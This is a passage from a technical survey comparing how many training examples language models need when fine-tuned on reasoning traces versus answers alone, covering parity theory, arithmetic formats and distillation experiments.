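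*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) relaxes the assumption that each question has only one correct output. Each hypothesis assigns a set of correct outputs to each question, and the learner sees just one of them. The difficulty of learning then depends on the class of intersections of at most $\ell + 1$ hypotheses, rather than on the original class, where $\ell$ is the largest number of correct outputs a question can have. A bound for a class with one correct trace per question therefore can't simply be reused when there are several.

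Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the usual fine-tuning loss, can also fail in this situation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an example with one question and two hypotheses. The question has 100 correct outputs under one hypothesis and 101 under the other, and the two sets share only one output. The larger set is the true one, but every demonstration shows the shared output. Each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over its own set, so the false one gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100, slightly above the true one's 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false hypothesis. The resulting model is right only when it produces the shared output, which is 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it is trained on. A real language model could avoid this failure by always copying the demonstrated output, which neither hypothesis allows.

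Mixing sources of traces also creates a computational problem. Joshi, Magen and colleagues showed that for linear thresholds, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from an unsorted mixture of correct traces by a slowly growing number of authors, although a small subset from any one author would be enough. It is still an open question how many examples such mixtures require if computation is ignored.

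## Why answers alone can be hard to learn from

Gradient descent may fail to find the right rule even when the training set contains enough information to identify it. How hard the rule is to find can determine how many examples a model needs in practice, and reasoning traces can make finding it much easier.

### Parity

The standard example is parity. The input is a string of $n$ bits, and the answer is whether the bits at $k$ hidden positions have an odd sum. These positions are the same in every example, and the learner has to work out which ones they are.

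With $n = 20$ and $k = 3$, there are 1,140 possible sets. Two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets. Ten examples leave about one wrong set on average, and after fifteen, the chance that none remain is over 96%. A program that checks all 1,140 sets therefore needs little more than ten answers. Checking every set becomes infeasible when $k$ is large, but Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving systems of linear equations, still works. Each example is an equation in $n$ unknowns, and Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that the number of examples needed is only proportional to $n$.

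Gradient descent improves a model a little at a time, so it relies on partly correct models doing better than wrong ones. In parity, a partly correct model does no better than a wrong one. Suppose the hidden set is positions 3, 8 and 14. A model that uses positions 3, 8 and 15 has two of the three right, but its answer is correct only when bits 14 and 15 are equal, which is half the time. A model that uses only positions 3 and 8 is also correct half the time. If the answer were the majority value of the three bits, bit 3 alone would predict it 75% of the time, and a model could find the positions one by one.

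Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient reveals about the hidden set. They fixed the model's weights and asked how much the gradient of the expected loss would vary if the hidden set were a different one. For a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of possible rules that are uncorrelated with one another, as parities are, they proved that

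$$\text{variance of the gradient across rules} \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where $G^2$ bounds the mean squared rate at which the model's output changes with its weights. With a squared loss, the gradient depends on the hidden set only through the correlation between the right answers and these rates of change. Because the rules are uncorrelated, the squares of all these correlations add up to at most $G^2$, and the average rule gets a share of $G^2/|\mathcal{H}|$. With 1,140 sets, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is typically no larger than about $G/34$. If the hidden set can be any subset of 30 bits, it is no larger than about $G/33{,}000$.

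The bound holds for networks of any size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network wide enough to represent every parity, but on inputs of about 30 bits, its accuracy stayed at chance throughout training. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument to rules that are only nearly independent of one another.

Parities are hard to learn with gradient descent as people normally use it, but some versions can learn them even from a tiny signal. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and the network starts from carefully constructed weights.

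### How running sums help

A trace for parity can record whether the running sum is odd (1) or even (0) after each hidden position. If bits 3, 8 and 14 are 1, 1 and 0, the trace is 1, 0, 0, and its last entry is the answer.

The first entry always equals bit 3, so it is perfectly correlated with one of the 20 input bits. The second entry depends only on the first entry and bit 8, and the third only on the second entry and bit 14. At each step, the model has to find one position out of 20, and it gets a clear signal when it does. Three such searches replace one search through 1,140 sets. For $k = 10$, ten such searches replace one search through 184,756 sets.

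Kim and Suzuki proved a large gap between training on traces and training on answers alone when $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. With answers alone, no algorithm that uses a polynomial number of approximate gradients can learn a random parity, even from exponentially many examples. The proof lets an adversary choose exponentially small errors in the gradients, and ordinary rounding errors may not resemble these. A one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update when it is trained on traces that combine the hidden bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Kim and Suzuki gave this transformer a built-in function for the parity of two bits, so it only had to learn which positions to combine.

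### Counting the examples

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves results about how many examples a simplified one-layer transformer needs to learn parity, for values of $k$ somewhat smaller than $n$. If the transformer makes only a fixed number of passes over a set of bare answers, it needs a number of examples exponential in $k$ to do better than chance, even though it can represent the parity rule and compute the answer in one forward pass. When the examples include running sums, it reaches perfect accuracy with a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

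The lower bound comes from limited memory, not from weak gradients. The transformer has too few weights to store the examples it has trained on, and it can't revisit them often enough to find the hidden set. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a larger network or to one that trains on the same examples many times.

Wen and colleagues trained standard GPT-2-style transformers, drawing new examples at every training step, and counted how many examples a model had trained on when it first scored 100% on a validation set. At $n = 30$, they tried one to four layers, one to four attention heads and values of $k$ from 1 to 4. As $k$ increased, the number of examples grew exponentially for models trained without traces and about linearly for models trained with them.

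At $n = 100$, a transformer with one layer and one head learned from traces at every value of $k$ tested between 20 and 100, and the number of examples it needed again grew roughly linearly with $k$. Without traces, it failed to learn within the limit of 10 million examples when $k$ was 4 or more. Four positions can be chosen from 100 in about 3.9 million ways, so in principle about 22 answers are enough to identify the right set.

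The trained models' attention patterns match the explanation. Attention weights determine how much a transformer uses each earlier position when it produces a token. In a model trained with $n = 40$ and $k = 20$, most of the attention weight at each trace token was on the hidden position to be added next. Models trained without traces also became accurate only when their attention narrowed to a few positions, but this took much longer.

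Answers alone can be enough when training repeats the same examples. For $n = 20$ and $k = 6$, Wen and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed set of 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. Almost every size of transformer reached perfect accuracy without traces within 1,000 passes over the data, though training with traces took only 5. A four-layer model also learned from 50,000 answers but failed with a million, so a shortage of answers cannot explain the failure.

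Wen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The attention of Qwen2-7B, a general language model, was more concentrated when problems came with written solutions than when they came with bare answers. Qwen2-Math-7B, a version with further training on mathematics, had even more concentrated attention when given the written solutions. This fits the idea that each step of a solution depends on only a few earlier tokens. But the test did not measure how many examples either method would need, and Qwen2-Math-7B differs from the general model in more than its exposure to traces.

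### When no efficient method is known

Gaussian elimination solves parity from answers alone, so parity shows only a weakness of gradient descent. Joshi and colleagues found a harder case in their framework, where a model applies the same next-token rule $T$ times and the last token is the answer.

Each trace splits into $T$ ordinary next-token examples, so any efficient algorithm for fitting a rule to such examples can also learn from traces. For linear thresholds, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits is large enough, each example gives a linear inequality in the weights, and linear programming can solve the resulting system in polynomial time.

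Without traces, on the order of $d^2$ answers are enough to determine a good threshold rule, however long the hidden computation is. But Joshi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from answers, even to a fixed error rate just below 50%. The assumption is that threshold circuits, which are networks of many such weighted sums, are hard to learn when they have a certain fixed number of layers. This would follow, for example, from the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. The proof shows how to imitate any such circuit by repeating a single threshold rule, so an efficient algorithm for learning the repeated rule from answers could also learn the circuits.

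Joshi and colleagues also built a class that can imitate any Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with a given number of states. For each state and symbol the machine might read, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with ten states and three symbols has 30 entries in its table, even if it runs for a million steps. The trace records every action, so the learner can reconstruct what the machine read at each step and copy the action into the table. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the number of states, not on the running time, and learning takes polynomial time. This result applies to traces that record every operation, whereas a person's solution to a word problem leaves many steps out.

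### Arithmetic, counted in examples and in tokens

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested different ways of writing the same sums. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits. The plain format is "128+367=495". The reversed format writes the answer's digits from right to left, so 495 becomes 594. Two other formats put steps before the answer. The brief one lists the digit and carry for each column, and the detailed one also writes out each column's calculation and the digits still to be added.

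| Format | Examples needed for 100% | Tokens per example | Tokens needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | more than 130,000 |
| Reversed answer | more than 4,000 | 15 | more than 60,000 |
| Brief steps | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed steps | **1,000** | 281 | 281,000 |

To reach 100% accuracy, a model trained on detailed steps needs less than a tenth as many examples as one trained on plain answers. But detailed steps make each example longer. When Lee and colleagues counted training tokens instead of examples, they found that answers written with their digits reversed needed the fewest, and that detailed steps needed more than twice as many as brief ones. After training, a model that uses detailed steps also writes 258 tokens for each sum, compared with 5 in the plain format.

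The reversed format contains no reasoning steps, yet it removes much of the difficulty. In the plain format, the model has to produce the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit in the question. For example, changing 128 + 371 to 129 + 371 changes the answer from 499 to 500, so the first digit changes too. When the answer is written from right to left, each digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry. As with parity, the model learns faster when each new token depends on little of what came before. The data ratio of detailed steps therefore depends heavily on the baseline, falling from more than 10 to somewhere above 4 if answer-only training uses reversed answers.

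With sums of up to ten digits, the plain format needed more examples as the numbers grew longer, while the other three needed about as many as before. None of the formats taught the models to add in general. A model trained with detailed steps on up to three digits failed on four-digit sums, often because it dropped a digit.

Pretrained models also benefited from training on detailed steps. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 addition examples each. When trained on plain answers, the largest model scored 34% and the smallest 0.3%. Training on detailed steps instead raised those scores to 99.5% and 99.8%.

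For the sine function, however, the steps did not help. The largest GPT-3 model got 11.0% of answers exactly right after training on plain answers and 10.3% after training on steps. When Lee and colleagues accepted answers within 0.005 of the true value, the scores were 85.5% and 72.8%. The steps came from a series with high powers of the input, which may be no easier to compute than the sine. A trace lacks the advantage that running sums have in parity if its steps are as hard as the original problem.

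*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that a small transformer learned to add four numbers in fewer training iterations when the work was broken into smaller steps. Standard training took about 60,000 iterations. Grouping the digits into hundreds, tens and ones before giving the answer reduced this to 10,000, and also writing the total of each group reduced it to 1,000. These figures count iterations, not distinct examples, so they only suggest that smaller steps also reduce the number of examples needed.

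*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) compared different reasoning traces. When the traces had the model guess large parts of a quotient at once, division accuracy was 8%, even after 100,000 training steps. With digit-by-digit long division and a curriculum that introduced the operations in stages, it reached 86.7% on a larger test. Multiplication did not improve, because its traces still required the model to add as many as nine numbers in one step. The experiment changed both the traces and the order of training, so the traces may not account for the whole gain in division.

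### What a single pass can compute

Traces can also help by giving the model more computation at test time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of sequential work before it produces each token. If an answer needs more than that, no set of weights can produce it in one pass, so no number of training examples will help unless the model writes intermediate tokens.

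According to Kim and Suzuki's review, Feng and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers of constant size can solve basic arithmetic tasks if they write out steps, but not if they give the solution directly. However, one layer can replace more than one written step. Sanford and colleagues (2024) showed, according to the same review, that the number of layers needed to follow a chain of links grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Such theorems describe what happens as problems grow while the network stays the same size, so they don't establish that a particular large model can't answer a particular short problem in one pass.

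The two explanations predict different learning curves. If the network cannot compute the answer in one forward pass, the answer-only curve levels off permanently. No amount of answer-only data can raise it above that level, so the data ratio there is infinite. If the network can compute the answer but training rarely finds the right weights, then more data, more passes over the data or better starting weights can still raise the curve.

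A plateau in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. In the addition experiments, accuracy with the plain format levelled off at a little over 85% with 10,000 examples. But when Lee and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 plain sums mixed with ordinary text and some worked sums, its plain answers became almost perfect once the prompt included a few solved examples. So the earlier plateau was not a limit on what the network could compute. Wen and colleagues' transformers learned parity from repeated bare answers for $n = 20$ and $k = 6$, so they could compute that too.

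An image experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues isolates the effect of training most cleanly, because it keeps computation at test time the same. Each input was a set of $k$ small images, each with one line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and another combined the scores. The experiment trained two versions of this architecture, one on only the final answer and the other also on the correct slope of every image. The version with slope labels learned much faster. For large $k$, the version without them made no progress in 20,000 training steps, eight times as many as the other version received. Intermediate labels can therefore make learning easier without adding computation at test time.

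Lee and colleagues tested the content of traces separately from their length. They replaced the digits and carries in the brief steps with random values but kept the final answers correct. The models still learned to add three-digit numbers with full accuracy, but they needed more examples than models trained on correct steps. The random tokens may have helped by providing extra computation, as filler tokens sometimes do.

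Some methods, such as the two-task method of Hsieh and colleagues, train a model on traces but have it answer without writing one first. These methods can also help separate the two explanations. But if they don't help on a task where writing traces does, the task may need the computation that comes with writing them, or training may have failed to carry the skill over to direct answers.

Continuous traces replace written steps with a short series of vectors, which the model feeds back into itself before it answers. The Coconut method starts from written steps and replaces them with vectors one at a time during training. CODI trains a student to answer from a few vectors while matching the internal activations of a teacher that writes the steps out. Both methods use more computation than answering directly, but less than writing a full trace.

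*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* compares such methods with written traces on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On GSM8K, with equation-only traces of about 25 tokens, the model scored 61.9% using written traces and 53.0% using CODI with six vectors. On MATH, a set of harder high-school problems whose traces run to hundreds of tokens, the scores were 23.8% and at most 9.9%. The wider gap on MATH could mean that long solutions need more sequential work than a few vectors allow, but the problems are also harder, which could also explain the gap. The comparison has no answer-only model, so it doesn't show how much either method gained over training without traces.

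Another test in the same paper suggests that compression itself causes only a limited loss of accuracy. One of the paper's methods compresses every two to four trace tokens into one vector. When the experimenters supplied the vectors for a complete correct solution written in sentences, the model kept 88% to 95% of the accuracy that written traces gave under the same conditions. When the model had to produce the vectors itself, it often made a mistake in an equation and based the rest of the solution on that mistake.

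## Measured learning curves with and without traces

Most experiments compare trace training with answer-only training at a single training-set size, which reveals little about the data ratio. Only a few plot a learning curve for both methods. Those from before 2025 used GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, a family of small Google models. These models are now obsolete and their accuracies are only of historical interest, but the best-known data ratios come from these early experiments, and newer experiments have many of the same weaknesses.

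### GSM8K, measured twice

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues got 20.6% on GSM8K from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on written solutions, and 5.2% from one trained on final answers alone. The comparison was a side check in a paper about training models to grade solutions. They plotted a learning curve for written solutions, with three runs at each training-set size, but gave only one score for answers alone. Their results therefore show only that the model needs more examples to reach 20.6% when trained on answers alone than when trained on written solutions (a data ratio above 1).

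A year later, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters on the same dataset and found almost no difference between training with traces (6.8%) and without them (6.1%). The two papers' answer-only scores are close, but their scores with traces differ by a factor of three.

Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K solutions written by people, whereas Ho and colleagues used traces from InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter teacher, and kept only those that ended in the right answer. The teacher solved about 42% of GSM8K problems, so the student probably trained on little more than 3,000 of them. Ho and colleagues trained their student for four passes over this data, while Cobbe and colleagues used 20 passes for their learning curve. Cobbe and colleagues' model could also use a calculator, and Ho and colleagues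 found that miscalculation caused a large share of their students' errors on arithmetic. Neither paper isolates the effects of these differences, but together they could make the benefit of traces on GSM8K anything from large to negligible, even with similar models and nearly the same answer-only baseline.

### Twelve tasks with one teacher

Ho and colleagues tested twelve tasks, including GSM8K. They prompted the teacher to think step by step, without worked examples, and trained the student to write the trace before the answer. On nine of the tasks, they also sampled several different traces per question, up to 64 for MultiArith and SVAMP and up to 8 for the other seven. The table gives the 6.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy in percent.

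| Task | Training questions | Answers only | One trace each | Several traces each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems) | 420 | 15.0 | 33.3 | **53.3** |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 700 | 20.7 | 12.7 | **30.3** |
| AddSub (word problems) | 276 | 25.2 | 21.0 | **31.1** |
| SingleEq (word problems) | 356 | **24.3** | 20.4 | **24.3** |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 7,473 | 6.1 | **6.8** | not tested |
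| AQuA (algebra, five choices) | 10,000 | 15.4 | **24.0** | not tested |
| Date Understanding | 258 | 14.4 | 60.4 | **83.8** |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 525 | 33.8 | 64.4 | **73.3** |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 350 | 32.7 | 52.7 | **62.0** |
| Coin Flip | 350 | 72.0 | 98.7 | **100.0** |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | **76.2** | 56.8 | not tested |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 1,603 | **65.2** | 55.0 | 58.2 |

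With one trace per question, trace training did better than answer-only training on seven tasks and worse on five, but several of the differences are too small to interpret. On SingleEq, the answer-only student solved 37 of 152 problems and the trace-trained student solved 31. On AQuA, guessing would score 20%, so neither student had learned much. Trace training was clearly better on MultiArith, Date Understanding, Shuffled Objects, Last Letter and Coin Flip, and clearly worse on SVAMP, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. The last two involve more recall of facts than calculation.

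Ho and colleagues also varied the number of training questions. On every task they plotted, the student's accuracy with traces rose as the training set grew. With answers alone, accuracy did not always rise, and it fell on Date Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions about calendar dates. Taken literally, this means that no amount of answer-only data would bring the student to 60.4% on that task, so the data ratio would be infinite.

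But other students learned Date Understanding from the same answers. After answer-only training, T5 models with 60, 220 and 700 million parameters scored 80.2%, 78.4% and 79.3%. With one trace per question, they scored 77.5%, 80.2% and 80.2%, so traces made little difference. The GPT-3 student's 14.4% is below the 17.1% that guessing would give. It failed to learn from the 258 answers, although the smallest T5 model, about a hundredth of its size, learned from them.

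Ho and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. T5 can relate every word of a question to every other word, while GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and writing a trace lets it repeat the key facts before it answers. They also trained the models differently, using the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3, with four passes over the data, but training the T5 models for up to 20 passes and reporting the best test score. The gap between 60.4% and 14.4% may therefore be due more to a badly trained baseline than to the information in the traces.

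Sampling several traces per question raised accuracy on all nine tasks where Ho and colleagues tried it, and on SVAMP it moved the trace-trained student from below the answer-only student to above it. It requires no new questions or labels, only more runs of the teacher, which they estimated could cost less than annotating more questions. But the comparison with answer-only training is uneven. MultiArith's 420 questions with 64 traces each make up to 26,880 training targets, so in four passes the student trains on each question as many as 256 times, while the answer-only student trains on each question four times. An answer-only student with 256 passes would have been a fairer baseline, since the small transformers of Wen and colleagues needed many passes over the same examples to learn parity from bare answers.

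Another doubt is that many test questions share a template with training questions and differ only in names and numbers. When Ho and colleagues kept whole templates out of the training set, the trace-trained student's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding. They ran this check only on trace training, so we don't know how the two methods compare on new templates.

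### Data ratios with traces as a second task

The best-known data ratios come from 2023 experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model on increasing fractions of four datasets. One version learned only from human-written answers, and the other learned from the same answers plus reasoning traces generated by a teacher model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

The student model uses the two-task layout, so at test time it writes only the answer and uses the same amount of computation per question as the answer-only model. Any gain therefore cannot come from extra computation at test time. Training still differs, because the two-task model processes each question twice and also learns the trace tokens.

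On all four datasets, the two-task model beat answer-only training on the full dataset while using only part of it.

| Dataset | Share of data needed to beat full answer-only training | Data ratio, at least | Full-data accuracy, answers only | Full-data accuracy, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence inference) | 12.5% | 8 | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| ANLI (harder sentence inference) | 25% | 4 | 43.6% | 49.6% |
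| CommonsenseQA | 75% | 1.33 | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 80% | 1.25 | 62.6% | 65.5% |

Each ratio is 1 divided by the fraction of the dataset used, so the ratio for e-SNLI is 1 / 0.125 = 8. These ratios are lower bounds because the answer-only curves stop at the full dataset size.

Although the data ratio on e-SNLI is 8, traces raised accuracy on the full dataset by only 1.1 percentage points. On ANLI, where the ratio is half as large, they raised it by 6.0. The e-SNLI curve is nearly flat by this point, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in the number of examples. Going from 12.5% to 100% of the data, which is three doublings, added at most 1.1 points to the accuracy of the trace-trained model, or about 0.4 points per doubling. An error of 0.4 points in either curve could therefore double or halve the data ratio. Even a test set of 10,000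 questions leaves a margin of about 0.6 points around a score of 89%. Traces may reduce the number of examples needed on e-SNLI, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than a ratio of 8 suggests.

The ratio on SVAMP may be small because the answer-only baseline was unusually informative. In the paper's example, a word problem about carpeting a room, the final answer is the expression "(11 × 15) − 16" rather than the number 149. Such an expression lists the operations, so it is close to a short trace. This would explain why answer-only training gave 62.6% here, whereas Ho and colleagues got 8.7% on SVAMP from a T5 model of the same size with slightly fewer training questions. If so, the ratio of 1.25 compares a trace with a compressed trace, and the ratio against bare numbers could be quite different.

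The gain depended on the output format. When Hsieh and colleagues used the same traces but had the student write the trace and then the answer, accuracy with the full training set was 88.9% on e-SNLI, 43.5% on ANLI, 61.4% on CommonsenseQA and 63.0% on SVAMP. All four scores are within one point of those from answer-only training, and two are lower, even though the student did more computation on each question.

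Later studies have retested the layout more often than the learning curves. In answer-first tests at one training-set size, Wadhwa and colleagues also found that traces can help a student that does not write them before answering. Bio-SIEVE, a 2023 model for deciding which medical studies belong in a systematic review, is a counterexample. According to *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026), its developers added a second task, writing the reason for excluding a study, and the model made worse decisions than when trained on the decisions alone. They attributed this partly to reasons that relied on a study's full text, when the model could read only the abstract. A side task may therefore do harm if the student cannot derive the trace from its input.

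### Learning curves from 2026

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, varied the number of training examples with and without traces, on a task where traces made results much worse. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, read a person's medical history and predicted whether that person would receive a dementia diagnosis within five years. Another model was given the correct outcome and wrote the traces. The score was ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who gets the diagnosis above a random one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5.

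With answers alone, the average score rose from 0.707 with 1,500 examples to 0.725 with 3,800 and 0.771 with 15,300. Models that wrote a free-form trace before the answer averaged 0.604 across the three training-set sizes, and the tenfold increase in data raised their average by only 0.030. A variant with numbered steps improved by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. These are averages over four learning rates, both models and seven ways of sampling the output, so poor settings pull them down. But even the best free-form configuration reached 0.698, which is below the answer-only average with 1,500 examples.

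At a score of 0.707, the data ratio is therefore below 1,500 / 15,300, or about 0.1. Trace-first training would have needed more than ten times as much data as answer-only training to reach that score, if it could have reached it at all. The exact limit depends on the settings. In a separate experiment with its own fixed settings, a trace-first Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.738 and the answer-only model reached 0.782.

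That experiment also included models trained to give the answer first and then the same trace. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.814 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.788, compared with 0.782 and 0.771 for answers alone. With a test set of only 853 people, these improvements are too small to establish a benefit, but they rule out that the traces harm a student model wherever they appear. Su and colleagues suspect the trouble arises because the traces' writer knew the outcome, while a student that writes the trace first does not.

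The other recent curves also show an advantage for traces, but a smaller one. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned InternVL2-2B, a video-language model with 2 billion parameters, on 0 to 900 multiple-choice questions about film clips. A 4-billion-parameter teacher wrote traces of at most 20 tokens. The team placed the traces after the answer, because placing them before it lowered accuracy and biased the student towards the last option in the list.

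Most of the improvement came from the choice of training questions, not from the traces. The most successful way of choosing them took the questions on which the untrained student hesitated most between its top two options. The untrained student scored 30.3%, and training on 900 questions gave these accuracies:

| How the questions were chosen | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.0% | 32.5% |
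| Least confident in the correct answer | 33.7% | 35.2% |
| Smallest gap between top two options | 36.3% | **38.3%** |

Replacing random questions with the ones that had the smallest gap raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding traces then raised it by another 2.0. Question selection also saved more data than traces did. Without traces, the student scored 34.9% with 300 well-chosen questions, more than with 900 random ones, so selection cut the number of questions needed by more than a factor of three. With traces, 600 well-chosen questions gave 37.8%, while 900 without traces gave 36.3%, so reaching 37.8% without traces would take more than 1.5 times as many questions. Answer-only accuracy had almost stopped rising by 900 questions, which a test with 1,200 confirmed, so even a much larger answer-only set might never have reached 37.8%.

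To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Singh and colleagues replaced them with unrelated text of similar length. Accuracy dropped to 28.0%, below that of the untrained student and 8.3 points below training on the same questions with no added text. The unrelated text came after the answer, so it could not have interfered with the answer at test time and must have lowered accuracy through its effect on training. The result suggests that longer targets do not help by themselves.

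The accuracy table in this paper contains a pattern that independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce. When Singh and colleagues chose questions on which the student had low confidence, the overall average without traces and the scores for all five question categories were each halfway, to within rounding, between the scores for the other two selection methods. Adding traces raised all six scores by exactly 1.50 points. The paper's numbers are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

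### Other comparisons since 2025

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports a larger effect on questions whose source documents may contradict one another. The model must answer with citations, or refuse if the documents do not support an answer. When trained on traces, it first gives a verdict on each document and names the kind of conflict among them. Mishra and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 862 examples with and without these traces, and tested them on 736 others. All scores are percentages.

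| Measure | Llama, answers only | Llama, with traces | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 57.8 | **69.4** | 51.2 | **68.0** |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 71.8 | **85.7** | 68.3 | **83.8** |
| Commitment to the right answer | 69.6 | **71.4** | 61.3 | **68.6** |
| Refusals that were justified | 69.6 | **88.2** | 66.9 | **86.5** |

Answer quality, which combines the second and third rows of the table, rose by 11.6 points for Llama and 16.8 for Qwen. Most of the rise came from citations. On the third row, which is closest to ordinary accuracy, Llama gained only 1.7 points, less than the paper's margin of error of 3.4. The models seem to have learned more from traces about when to refuse and how to support a claim than about how to find the right answer.

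The trace-trained models had two advantages besides the traces. They had 27 or 48 extra training examples, or 3% to 6% more. They were also trained separately on parts of the task, such as judging the documents without answering, which increased the number of training items from 10,344 to about 13,000.

A harder problem is that these traces contain labels the answer-only model never sees. A typical training example has seven documents, and the trace gives a verdict on each. Mishra and colleagues propose training on the same labels without arranging them as a trace, but they have not yet done it. Their experiment shows that the extra annotation helped at this one training-set size, but not how much of the gain came from writing out the reasoning and how much from having about seven more labels per example. The model trained on traces also takes more compute to run, because its outputs were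 about ten times as long.

Two smaller comparisons show how much the result can depend on the student model. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a teacher model wrote answers and traces for questions about monitoring industrial equipment. Removing the traces lowered the performance of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.2% but slightly improved that of Ministral-8B, a model of the same size. Both versions of each student were trained on the teacher's answers, so the source of the answers cannot explain these results.

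*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports a more consistent benefit from traces. Training with traces gave the highest accuracy for three of four models that handle both images and text, and came close to answer-only training for the fourth. Asking the answer-only models to write out their reasoning at test time lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 9.4 points. The benefit therefore probably doesn't come from test-time computation alone, though that computation could still matter in combination with training on traces.

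### Teacher knowledge, discarded questions and chance

In most of these experiments, a stronger model wrote the traces, so they carried some of its knowledge. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate this with the carpet problem. A trace that includes "Area = length × width" gives the student a fact that it might otherwise need many answers to infer. Anyone with access to such a teacher does need fewer labelled examples, but the reduction comes partly from using the teacher, and people who write traces without outside help may not get the same ratio.

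In one test, Hsieh and colleagues had PaLM write the answers as well as the traces, so that the models trained with and without traces learned from the same teacher. Traces still improved accuracy on all four datasets, and training with traces on 12.5% of the e-SNLI questions was again enough to beat answer-only training on the full set. In another test, they used a 20-billion-parameter model instead of PaLM to write the traces. The gain from traces on the full dataset shrank most in arithmetic, falling from 2.9 to 0.4 points on SVAMP. It fell from 6.0 to 4.6 points on ANLI and hardly changed on CommonsenseQA.

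Neither check removes the teacher's influence, because a trace still contains more of the teacher's text than an answer does. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having one teacher respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and then off. However, it compared students trained with equal computation rather than equal numbers of examples, so its results do not give the ratio of examples needed with and without traces.

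Discarding wrong traces creates a different problem because it changes both the number and difficulty of the examples. For Date Understanding, Ho and colleagues used all 258 questions for answer-only training, but only the 170 that the teacher got right for training on traces. The discarded questions were probably harder than average.

Because of this loss, the data ratio depends on whether we count traces or labelled questions. When Ho and colleagues trained the GPT-3 student on a random 123 of the 170 traces, it scored 50.5%, compared with 14.4% when trained on 258 answers. Counting only the traces used in training, the data ratio at 50.5% is above 258 / 123, or 2.1. But the teacher was right on about two questions in three, so producing 123 usable traces takes about 187 labelled questions, and the ratio in labelled questions is above 258 / 187, or 1.4. The lower ratio is the relevant one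 for a user who has to pay for labels. On GSM8K, where the same teacher failed on more than half of the problems, the correction would be larger.

Su et al. and Singh et al. kept nearly every question by showing the teacher the correct answer before it wrote the trace. But a teacher given the answer can write a justification for it instead of working it out, and a student that has to reason before answering may be unable to imitate that justification.

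Few of these experiments include enough repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. This variation can change a study's conclusion, as the T5 models of Ho and colleagues show. After answer-only training on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, the models with 60, 220 and 700 million parameters scored 22.1%, 51.6% and 20.9%. Model size cannot plausibly explain this rise and fall, so the largest model's training run probably failed. With traces, the same three models scored 29.5%, 45.4% and 54.2%. Traces would therefore appear to lower accuracy by 6 points in a study that tested only the 220-million-parameter model, but to raise it by 33 points in one that tested only the 700-million-parameter model.

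## How the task, the model's size and its prior training change the result

The experiments so far disagree partly because they used different tasks and student models. Larger comparisons have varied the task, the student's size and its earlier training one at a time. Each uses a single training-set size. If accuracy rises with more data under both methods, each comparison shows whether the data ratio is above 1 (traces help) or below 1 (traces hurt), but not how far.

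### Eighteen tasks with one student

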